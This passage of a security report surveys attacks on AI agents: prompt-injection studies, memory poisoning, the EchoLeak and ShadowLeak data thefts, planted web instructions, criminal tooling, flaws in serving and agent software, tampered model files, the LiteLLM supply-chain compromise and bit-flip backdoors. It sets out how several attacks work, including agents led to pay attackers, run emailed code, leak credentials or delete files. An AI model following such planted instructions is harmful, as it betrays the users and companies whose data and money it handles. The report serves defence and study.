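The phrase "upper bound" still needs some care, because the figures are best read as the results of typical attempts under generous conditions. They cover a single turn, in which the agent could make several tool calls but the attacker could not adapt to its replies and build up an attack in stages. The rates average over participants of very different skill, most of whose attempts failed. An attacker who began with the 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 would do much better than that average. The concealment requirement also excluded many harmful actions.

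*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a different design and found much higher success rates. It tested 19 models on long computing tasks in which the agent could run any command inside an isolated machine. The researchers planted prepared attacks in places such as file names, configuration files and the output of other programs. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a language model that judged the records, and 15.4% according to automatic checks. Success rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, and no model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time.

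These numbers are compatible with the Arena's because *INFUSE* did not require concealment and included small and old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside newer ones such as GPT-5.4. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks also tended to fall to more attacks, possibly because they read more planted text. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared tasks within one model, they found no link between the number of steps and successful attacks.

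### Memory poisoning

In the Arena, a planted instruction had to work immediately. Some agents, however, keep a memory, a store of notes that the software adds to later prompts. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false or hostile note into that store, so the attack can outlast the session in which it began.

Suppose the invoice agent reads an email claiming that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent saves the new account number. A month later, a clerk asks it to pay a new invoice from that supplier. The software adds the saved note to the prompt, and the agent pays the attacker. The clerk's request and the invoice were both genuine, and somebody may have deleted the original email weeks earlier. Unless the software records where each note came from, the false account number looks like information the company gave the agent.

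This payment is an induced mistake by the test used for the inflated bank transfer, because the agent did its user's task with false information. But if the agent saved the note because of an instruction in the email, the attacker briefly controlled the agent and used that control to prepare the later mistake.

A note can also contain an instruction instead of a false fact, which gives the attacker control of later sessions too. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted spyware instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. Such an instruction resembles a backdoor but is easier to remove, because the owner can read and delete a note, whereas nobody can read and delete a behaviour spread across a model's weights.

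A false claim that the agent does not save disappears from its prompt when the session ends. Khodayari and colleagues found one website with 541 copies of a text declaring that its page was the authoritative source on a topic and that AI systems should trust no other. An agent that believes this may give a wrong answer during that session.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attack first manipulated what Copilot included in its answer, then used that to steal data.

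The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions written to look like normal business text. The attack starts when the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetches the image automatically, and the request carries the details to the attacker. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, because the employee only has to use Copilot as usual.

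Copilot is an example of a confused deputy, because it had access to the company's files and the attacker did not. Microsoft had prepared for such attacks. Reddy and Gujral explain that the email got past a classifier trained to detect planted instructions, and Copilot's answer got past a filter for outside links and a restriction on where images could come from. The link filter and image restriction were ordinary software controls with gaps in them, so EchoLeak combined a weakness in learned behaviour with weaknesses in code.

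Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customers who had been attacked this way.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, though the theft was a demonstration. EchoLeak also had a precedent in the same product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that researchers found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

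A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request that sent the data came from the provider's servers, so the victim's computer and company network might show no trace of it. A lack of reported thefts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an attack that runs on the victim's machine.

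### Planted instructions on the open web

Real attacks are harder to find than demonstrations. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two services that scan internet servers, and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

Most of these instructions were not criminal. In the main web sample, 81% of the instructions were written by site operators for their own pages. Roughly 4,000 in the whole collection were meant to protect content from AI systems, 3,000 to reveal automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Requests for random numbers were the most common type.

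Google's April 2026 scan of web archives had similar results. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of instructions to steal data or delete files, which mostly looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the absolute increase may be small.

Both searches began with phrases known from earlier injections, so they would probably have missed an email like the one in EchoLeak, which was worded like an ordinary business request. Public web archives also don't contain private email. Google's finding of low skill therefore applies to the attacks that are easiest to find.

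Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found ten examples of planted instructions on live sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One was plainly meant to steal and contained full directions for an agent to make a $5,000 PayPal payment. Another was written to make coding assistants delete files. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took repeated wording across sites as a sign of shared tools.

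### Evidence of criminal use

SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a fraud that the security company Zscaler investigated. A website offered programmers a fake code package. Its off-screen text contained instructions for AI agents to pay a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency, along with code for the transfer. Zscaler linked the same person or group to ten code repositories tied to similar sites.

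This site was an observed attack, because someone other than researchers built it and put it online. It is unclear whether it ever worked, since the attacker's wallet had received some payments but none for the amount the site requested. When Zscaler let an agent visit the site in an isolated test, 4 of 26 models paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. This demonstration makes real victims plausible but doesn't confirm any.

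Other observed attacks targeted AI systems used as inspectors. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, reported what it called the first known use of planted instructions to evade an AI system that reviews advertisements, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. An advertiser who deceives such a system gets an ad wrongly approved without needing access to anyone's account.

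The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a similar tactic by a state-aligned group, which put a prompt about nuclear weapons in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. The group probably wanted the model to refuse to continue, so that a safeguard against misuse would help the script avoid inspection. This shows that capable attackers now plan for AI defenders, but it is not evidence that ordinary criminals do.

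Criminals have also begun to trade in these methods. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed forums were developing and advertising tools for indirect injection, including methods that use calendar invitations and malicious advertisements. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the sellers charge by subscription. Their marketing shows that they expect demand, but they have an incentive to exaggerate what their tools can do.

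The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that combined mentions of agents, indirect injection and a common standard for connecting agents to tools rose by 67%. Since the figure covers all three subjects, much of the growth may be unrelated to injection. Jailbreaking remained the most popular AI topic on the forums and grew by about three quarters. This suggests that criminals still talk more about getting models to work for them than about hijacking other people's agents.

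## Flaws in the software around the model

The programs that load a model, pass it text and carry out its tool calls can contain errors. An attacker who exploits one may be able to change a decision without influencing the model, whereas a planted instruction works because of what the model has learned.

### What counts as a software vulnerability

A software vulnerability is an error in code or configuration that lets an attacker do what the design forbids. This definition depends on a specification, a description of what the program should and should not do. If the specification allows only managers to release large payments, but a clerk can release one by editing a web address, the program has a vulnerability. A programmer can usually find the lines that skip the permission check, correct them, and write a test that will fail if the error returns.

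Learned behaviour is spread across a model's weights, so a weakness in it has no single location. The developer can retrain the model and measure whether attacks succeed less often, but can't show that the weakness is gone.

Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) describes one view that AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules that a system inferred from data, and another that only the outcome counts. On the second view, a command that leaks secrets is a vulnerability whether it passed through a database or a language model. That view is right about the harm, but how to fix a vulnerability depends on how it works.

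According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, Meta paid a researcher $300,000 for reporting a flaw in machines that its staff used to test Muse, its AI agent. A check accepted any request that carried a label from an internal program, and after a system migration, requests from outside carried the label as well. Meta fixed the check and stopped trusting requests that seemed to be internal. It also paid $90,000 for a report of an attack in which a web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta reported that its classifiers now detect the original technique and 100 variations. Unlike the first repair, this one covers known versions of an attack rather than removing a cause, and nobody outside Meta has confirmed how well it works.

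Companies also treat the two kinds of weakness differently when outsiders report them. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among vendors whose policies took a position on a given issue, 91% accepted reports of violations of ordinary security goals, 71% accepted prompt injection and only 27% accepted jailbreaks. A CVE number therefore doesn't reliably show whether a flaw lies in the model or in the software around it. EchoLeak has one, although it began with a model following instructions in an email.

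### Serving software: NVIDIA Triton

Some serving software is open to the internet, so an error in it can give a stranger access. Triton Inference Server is NVIDIA's open-source program for running models built with different tools. Its Python backend consists of two programs, one that handles requests and one that runs the model. They exchange data through a shared region of memory whose name should stay private.

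Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, a report from the security company that found the flaws, describes how an attacker could combine them:

1. The attacker sends an unusually large request. The backend can't process it and returns an error message that includes the name of the private region.
2. Triton lets clients name a memory region for their inputs and outputs, which avoids sending large amounts of data over the network. It doesn't check whether the region belongs to the client, so the attacker supplies the leaked name.
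3. Triton then reads from and writes to its own private memory at the attacker's request. By altering the control data stored there, the attacker may be able to run code on the server.

The attacker needs no account or password. Wiz says the consequences include stolen models and data, and manipulated model output. An intruder could change an account number after the invoice model had read it correctly. Wiz withheld the details of the last step. Its report is evidence that a takeover was possible, but it mentions no attacks by criminals.

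The flaws are CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the first as an out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it. The entry rates its severity at 8.1 out of 10 and lists data tampering as a possible result. NVIDIA fixed the chain in version 25.07.

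Researchers at another security company found two more memory errors in Triton at about the same time. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) reports that both had a severity score of 9.8 and could let a remote attacker crash the server. It adds that, given Wiz's findings, an attacker could realistically run code too. Automated tools had flagged the suspicious code, but a person had to work out how an attacker could reach it.

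### Agent tools: MS-Agent and mcp-remote

An agent's tools often pass text to a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. Command injection occurs when the shell receives text from outside and runs part of it as a command. It resembles the SQL injection described earlier, but the injected commands go to the operating system instead of a database.

MS-Agent, a framework for building agents made by the open-source AI platform ModelScope, includes a tool that lets the model run shell commands. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), an advisory from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes a flaw in this tool, CVE-2026-2256. Before a command reaches the shell, a function checks it against a list of forbidden patterns. An attacker can plant an instruction in a document that the agent is asked to summarise, with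 the command worded so that it matches none of the patterns. The shell then runs the command with all the agent's permissions.

This attack works only if the model follows the planted instruction and the function lets the resulting command through. A more resistant model would follow such instructions less often, but a sound check would stop the command even if the attacker had completely deceived the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026) rates the flaw 6.5, or medium. That may understate the danger for an agent that reads material from strangers all day, because a general score can't account for how a particular company uses the framework.

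The model plays no part in mcp-remote. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, which programs called MCP servers provide. Some desktop applications could originally connect only to servers on the same computer, so mcp-remote relays messages between them and servers elsewhere. When a server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in the user's browser.

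JFrog, which found CVE-2025-6514, explains in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) that mcp-remote didn't check an address it received from the server. A malicious server could send one that the operating system would treat as a program to run. On Windows, this gave the attacker full control over the command. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had limited control over what they did. The attack only worked if the user connected to a malicious server or used an unencrypted connection that someone on the local network could intercept. The flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity, and version 0.1.16 fixes it.

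This attack happens while the application is still connecting to the server, before the model has received any text from it, so training the model against prompt injection would not help.

### Permission checks: Claude for Chrome

A permission check tests whether a request comes from someone entitled to make it. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets its Claude models act on web pages and in accounts where the user is signed in. Other extensions run in the same browser, so Claude for Chrome has to distinguish its user's requests from theirs.

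In April 2026, the security company LayerX reported ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Claude for Chrome that let other browser extensions send Claude any instruction. Anthropic responded by restricting outside requests to nine fixed tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), another company, Manifold Security, then found that Claude for Chrome starts one of these tasks when it detects a click on a certain button on Anthropic's website. Browsers record whether a person or a script produced each click, but Claude for Chrome didn't check this record. Any other extension that could run a script on the site could therefore forge a click and start a task. Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments.

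By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. In the "Act without asking" mode, the task runs immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 in the "Act without asking" mode. Even in the default mode, a user may approve the task out of habit, because the approval box describes an ordinary task from a product the user trusts.

Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that the earlier repair limited which requests could be made but did not restrict who could make them. The repair was still worthwhile, since an attacker who can choose among nine tasks is far less dangerous than one who can write any instruction. Manifold proposes a one-line fix that rejects clicks made by scripts.

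Manifold's classification of its attack as indirect prompt injection is hard to justify, because the attacker writes no text for the model. The extension loads one of Anthropic's own prompts, and Claude does what it should do after a genuine click. The Hacker News reports that the attack worked with each of three Claude models, and places the bug in the extension. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups the finding with three other attacks from the same ten days in July, including one on an agent's memory, and argues that they share one flaw. All four exploit the access that users give to agents, but they need different fixes. One line of code could stop the forged click, while stopping an agent from relying on a false memory would take more than that.

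### Images that change when software shrinks them

The software around a model can also corrupt a decision even when no one has broken into the machine. Most image models accept pictures only up to a certain size, so a program shrinks larger ones first. An image-scaling attack exploits this step so that the model receives a different picture from the one a person sees.

Suppose the company scans invoices at 2,000 by 2,000 pixels and the model accepts images of 500 by 500. The simplest scaling method keeps every fourth pixel in every fourth row, so the model receives one pixel in 16. An attacker who knows the method and both sizes can work out which pixels will be kept and change only those. At full size, the clerk sees the original invoice with faint, scattered specks. But the attacker controls every pixel in the shrunken image, so it can show a different account number. It could also show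 an instruction, which would make the attack a prompt injection.

An image-scaling attack differs from an adversarial example, though both start with altered pixels. The attacker needs no gradient and no knowledge of the model's weights, and the same image would work against any model that uses the same scaling program. The model correctly identifies the picture it receives, so a more accurate model would be just as vulnerable.

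The scaling program may also work exactly as its manual describes. The vulnerability lies in the system as a whole, whose designers assumed that the model would process the same invoice the clerk saw. Changing the scaling method largely removes the vulnerability. If the program averages each block of 16 pixels, changing one pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness moves the average by only about 16. The attacker would then have to alter most of the block, which the clerk could see. The company could also show the clerk the shrunken picture, so that the clerk could spot any difference from the paper invoice before payment.

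### Rounding errors and robustness proofs

A robustness proof is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input within a stated limit ε can alter the model's answer. There is a simple proof for the linear invoice classifier from earlier, which has 1,000 weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and gives the forged invoice a score of 1. If an attacker can change each input by at most 0.00999999, the score can fall by at most 0.00999999 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.999999. The score stays at least 0.000001 above zero, so the classifier will always call the invoice forged.

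The proof uses exact numbers, but computers usually round. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, and adding 1,000 products in that format can produce an error larger than 0.000001. The program could therefore calculate a score just below zero for an altered invoice and pass it, although the proof says that this can't happen. The order of the additions matters too. In 32-bit arithmetic:

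- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, because the format has no room for 16,777,217
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Different chips and libraries add in different orders, so a guarantee checked on one machine may fail on another.

Rounding errors do little practical harm in an honestly built model. They matter only when the score is already very close to the border, and an attacker who can get that close could usually cross it with a slightly larger change. A dishonest supplier, however, could build a network with huge values that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave a remainder, or erase a signal, in rounded arithmetic. A proof that ignored rounding would then certify behaviour that the running program doesn't have. Verifiers can prevent this by calculating the worst possible rounding error for the program actually in use and requiring the proof's margin to exceed it.

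### Manus: an email that became a program

In most of the cases so far, the model and the software are easy to separate. This is harder with Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail and run code on its provider's servers. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes tests by the security company Salt Labs. The researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus flagged it to the user as malicious. Salt Labs concluded that the agent had begun to follow the instruction before a separate safeguard interrupted it.

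The researchers then disguised the content. After trying other encodings, they sent a harmless test program written in a form of JavaScript that uses only a handful of different characters. Manus ran the program on the server while trying to decode the text for display, and warned the user afterwards.

The model showed bad judgement in how it handled data, because it tried to make an unreadable email readable with a method that executed the contents. By the test used throughout this report, this looks like an induced mistake, since the agent seems to have been doing its own task rather than obeying the sender. That classification depends on Salt Labs' interpretation of what the agent was trying to do.

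The software turned that mistake into an action the attacker had chosen. It ran text from a stranger's email as code and gave a warning only after the code had run. A program could enforce a rule against running code from an email without understanding the email, if it kept track of where the text came from. That would be hard to do perfectly, because a model can rewrite text before passing it to a tool. Checking code before running it is much easier, but a check that recognises only familiar disguises would have missed this one even before execution.

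Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. TechRadar doesn't explain the fix, so it is unclear whether Manus now blocks one encoding or all code that arrives by email. The test ran only a basic statement, so it showed that a sender could get Manus to run code sent by email, but not how much of the user's data or how many other accounts a hostile program could have reached.

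### How well patches work

Every flaw in the table comes down to a check that the software omitted or did badly:

| Flaw | What the software should have checked | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Triton | Whether a memory region belongs to the client | Fixed on 4 August 2025 |
| mcp-remote | Whether a login address is a web address | Fixed by 9 July 2025 |
| MS-Agent | Whether the agent's task permits a command | No patch on 2 March 2026 |
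| Claude for Chrome | Whether a person made the click | No patch on 14 July 2026 |

NVIDIA published a fix 81 days after Wiz reported the flaw. Companies that run Triton themselves then had to install the fix, and those that didn't remained exposed to a flaw that was now public. A provider that hosts its own agent can repair it for all users at once, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak.

A flaw that is easy to find may still go unfixed. CERT/CC told ModelScope about the MS-Agent flaw on 15 January 2026 and had received no statement when it published the advisory in March. Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May to Anthropic, which closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. Eight releases later, the relevant code was identical. The Hacker News confirmed this independently by unpacking the July version.

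A patch also leaves the agent's access unchanged. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, separates implementation bugs, which vendors fix, from the authority an agent has while it works. Fixing a bug does protect the users who would have been attacked through it, so his claim that two rounds of patches in 2026 produced "no reduction in exposure" is too strong, but the next bug in Claude for Chrome will expose the same inbox.

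### When a blocklist is the only barrier

Input validation means checking that data has an acceptable form before using it. It works well when there are few acceptable forms. For example, a login address should begin with "http://" or "https://", so mcp-remote can reject everything else without a programmer having to anticipate every dangerous address.

Shell commands have no such simple form, and MS-Agent relied on a blocklist, a list of what to reject. Attackers can get around a blocklist by writing a banned command differently, because the shell interprets and rewrites text before running it, while the filter checks only the original. They can also cause the same harm with other commands, since ordinary programs can delete or overwrite files when given certain options. An attacker needs to find only one gap, and adding patterns after each attack leaves the other gaps open. CERT/CC recommends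 replacing the blocklist with a strict allowlist, which names the permitted commands and rejects the rest. Someone still has to consider what each permitted command can do.

*GuardFall*, a survey of eleven open-source agents by Adversa AI, which sells AI security, found that ten left the path from model to shell exploitable in at least one documented configuration. Some of the ten had blocklists, while others relied on a person's approval or on a sandbox that the user could switch off. The exception, a coding assistant called Continue, splits a command into parts much as the shell would and asks the user about anything it can't classify. None of 21 disguised commands got through its check without a request for permission. But in the command-line version's unattended mode, 18 of 24 test attacks ran or would have run, so the protection depended largely on the person answering the requests.

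Adversa AI argues that teams trust the blocklist and therefore stop reviewing commands. If so, a weak blocklist leaves teams less safe than having none, because their own review was the better safeguard.

### What a sandbox can contain

A sandbox is an isolated environment with its own files and limited connections. If an agent runs a destructive command inside one, the command damages a copy that the company can throw away. Unlike a blocklist, this protection doesn't depend on identifying the command as dangerous. CERT/CC recommends sandboxes for agents that use a shell, or at least giving them only the permissions their tasks need.

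Sandboxes are software too and have vulnerabilities. Before its work on Triton, Wiz reported two flaws in other NVIDIA software that let a program escape from a container, a common kind of sandbox. A sandbox still makes an attack harder, because the attacker would need such an escape as well as a way in.

The more basic limit is that a sandbox protects the computer but not the agent's decisions. *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*, published by bdtechtalks, reports research by the security company Lasso on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed environment for an agent called OpenClaw. Lasso found that planted instructions could still make the agent leak data or rewrite its own instructions. An invoice agent has the same problem. The company can block its access to every file on the server, but the agent needs the payment function to do its job, and a false payment leaves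 the sandbox by the same route as a genuine one.

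## Tampered model files, packages and hardware

The flaws in Triton, mcp-remote and similar programs were developers' mistakes. An attacker can also tamper with something before a company installs it. The supply chain of an AI system consists of everything it depends on that other people make or run. For the invoice agent, this includes:

- the datasets that trained the model
- the file of weights, which the company may have downloaded from a public site
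- libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that programs import
- build systems, which automatically test, assemble and publish software
- the chips that store the weights and do the arithmetic

An attacker who tampers with a popular library reaches everyone who installs the next version, while one who breaks into a single company usually reaches only that company. Libraries also import other libraries, so a company can install malicious code from a project it has never heard of.

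### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects, such as a trained model, to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. Some objects need a function to rebuild them, so the format has one instruction that imports a function by name and another that calls it. The format doesn't limit which functions a file can name. A malicious file can name the function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it while loading the model. The remaining instructions can then rebuild a working model, so the user sees nothing unusual.

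The pickle format allows this by design, and Python's documentation tells users to load only pickle files they trust. Scanners look for dangerous function names but, like any blocklist, miss whatever isn't listed. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious files on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that the site's scanner had not flagged. Both files were broken after the harmful instructions, so the scanner couldn't process them, but Python ran the instructions before it reached the fault.

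PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, saves models with pickle. Its restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, allows only the functions needed to rebuild tables of numbers and a few other simple objects. An allowlist like this is safer than a scanner, but the code that enforces it can also have errors. CVE-2025-32434, published in April 2025, is a flaw that let a crafted file run code even in the restricted mode, in versions up to 2.5.1. Companies that had followed the standard advice to use this mode were exposed until they upgraded to version 2.6, which fixed the flaw.

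### What safetensors changes

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, leaves out the instructions. The file starts with a short header that lists each table's name, number type, shape and position. The rest is raw numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The format has no way to express a function call. The loading program could still have a memory error like those in Triton, but a 2023 audit by Trail of Bits found no flaw that let a file run code.

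The safetensors format doesn't check what the weights do. In the earlier example of an invoice classifier that learned to pass forgeries with a blue dot, the backdoor was a single weight of 6 that should have been 0. A safetensors file would store that 6 like any other number. It would also store the weights of the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained, whose backdoors are spread across many weights. Some model downloads also include separate Python files for unusual designs, which safetensors doesn't make safe.

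### How attackers reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python libraries. According to Datadog Security Labs, these were releases of the real project, not packages with similar names.

The attack began with another supplier. Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM's build system ran it as a safety check. Aqua Security's *Update* (2026) describes the first three steps below, and Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's own account, describe the last two:

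1. In late February, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's project on GitHub, a site where developers store code and automate work on it. The attacker obtained an access token, which works like a password for programs.
2. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the break-in and replaced its credentials, but missed some that still worked.
3. On 19 March, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on its GitHub tool to malicious code. The tool stole credentials first and then ran a normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.
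4. LiteLLM's build system ran a compromised copy of Trivy because it had not fixed which version to use. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived tokens for publishing LiteLLM.
5. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers apparently uploaded both versions straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's build system. The source code on GitHub remained clean, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

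The Trivy compromise could spread widely. More than 10,000 GitHub workflows used the tool whose labels the attackers redirected, according to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces malicious versions of telnyx, a library for telephone services, to the same compromise. Trend Micro attributes the wider campaign to a criminal group called TeamPCP with medium to high confidence.

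### The malicious LiteLLM releases

Accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert for the British health service, gives times 2 hours 59 minutes apart. The 40-minute figure is almost certainly wrong, because PyPI did not receive its first report until 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload.

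PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000, but PyPI distributes the packages and is the better source. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems often install the same library many times.

The downloads also show how many users accept new versions automatically. PyPI estimated 1,700 LiteLLM installs a minute, which would be about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of that, consistent with PyPI's conclusion that 40–50% of installs fetched the latest version.

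The malicious code searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run software together. In version 1.82.7, the code was in LiteLLM's gateway program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the malware could run even if no program used LiteLLM.

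The code stole keys, and none of these accounts reports that it also changed a model's answers. It could have, because LiteLLM handles both the prompts sent to a model and the model's answers. The stolen keys could also let an attacker log in to a company's payment system.

### Did an autonomous bot start the attack?

Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, blamed the theft of Trivy's token on an autonomous AI bot. Robert (2026), in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, likewise wrote that no human had carried out the attack. The bot's GitHub account, hackerbot-claw, did attack Trivy and several other projects, and described itself as an autonomous research agent running on a Claude model.

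The timing contradicts the claim that the bot came first. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) traces the theft to a different account, which sent its attack code to Trivy at 00:19 UTC on 27 February and probably had the token within nine minutes. The bot's campaign began about five hours later. The maintainers' timeline, which Robert reproduces, shows someone misusing the token from 12:01 that day, but the bot did not send its own request to Trivy until 03:17 on 28 February.

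Because of similarities in the logs, Trivy's maintainers initially thought the same person controlled both accounts. Aqua Security's later review found that the bot's software signature and behaviour differed from those in the other events. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a timeline by a researcher at the security company Wiz, quotes this finding and rates as false the claim that the bot compromised Trivy.

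"False" is a little too strong, because BoostSecurity found signs that the bot also used a stolen Trivy credential. On 28 February, Trivy's service account created branches with the same unusual emoji name that the bot used elsewhere. Still, the bot probably did not start the chain that led to LiteLLM. It is also uncertain whether the bot was autonomous, since the main evidence is the account's description of itself.

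The attackers also used the supply chain to deliver planted instructions to AI agents. Robert reports that they used Trivy's token to publish malicious versions of its code-editor extension. The extension started five AI coding agents on the developer's computer in their most permissive modes and prompted them to collect credentials.

### What one flipped bit can do

An attacker can also change the weights after a clean file has loaded. One method, Rowhammer, exploits the fact that memory chips store bits as electrical charges in closely packed rows. A program that accesses one row very rapidly can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row and flip a bit there from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, even without permission to write to that row.

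The effect depends on which bit flips. The common 32-bit format stores a number as a sign bit s, an 8-bit exponent e and a 23-bit fraction f:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/2²³)

Take a weight of 0.1 from the invoice classifier. It equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁴, so the exponent is 123, or 01111011 in binary.

| Bit flipped | New exponent | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 123 | about 0.1, changed by less than 0.00000001 |
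| Exponent bit worth 4 | 127 | 1.6 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | 251 | about 3.4 × 10³⁷ |

A weight of 3.4 × 10³⁷ is so much larger than the other 999 that the classifier's answer depends almost entirely on whether one input is positive or negative. This destroys the classifier's accuracy but gives the attacker little control, and the company would soon notice that the classifier was rejecting good invoices.

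The change from 0.1 to 1.6 is more useful to an attacker, who can use a flip like it to create a backdoor. Suppose a weight is −0.1 and its input measures a mark that ordinary invoices don't have, so the input is normally 0. Flipping the same exponent bit makes the weight −1.6, which doesn't affect ordinary invoices. The attacker then takes a forged invoice with a score of 1 and triggers the backdoor by adding a mark that raises the input to 2. Without the flip, the mark would lower the score to 0.8, and the classifier would be 69% confident that the invoice is forged. With the flip, the score falls to −2.2 and the confidence to 10%.

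### GPUHammer and OneFlip

GPUHammer, published in 2025 by researchers at the University of Toronto, was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. On an NVIDIA A6000, the researchers found eight bits they could flip. Flipping one high exponent bit in a 16-bit weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

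OneFlip, by researchers at George Mason University, creates a backdoor in a model by flipping a single bit. The attacker first studies a copy of the model and chooses a weight in its last layer that would become moderately larger if one of its exponent bits were flipped. The attacker then uses gradients to design an image pattern that strongly activates the input to that weight. After Rowhammer flips the bit, the model tends to give any image with the pattern the attacker's chosen label. Across several image classifiers, the pattern worked 99.6% of the time on average, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%.

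| | GPUHammer | OneFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Result | General loss of accuracy | Chosen wrong answer when the trigger is present |
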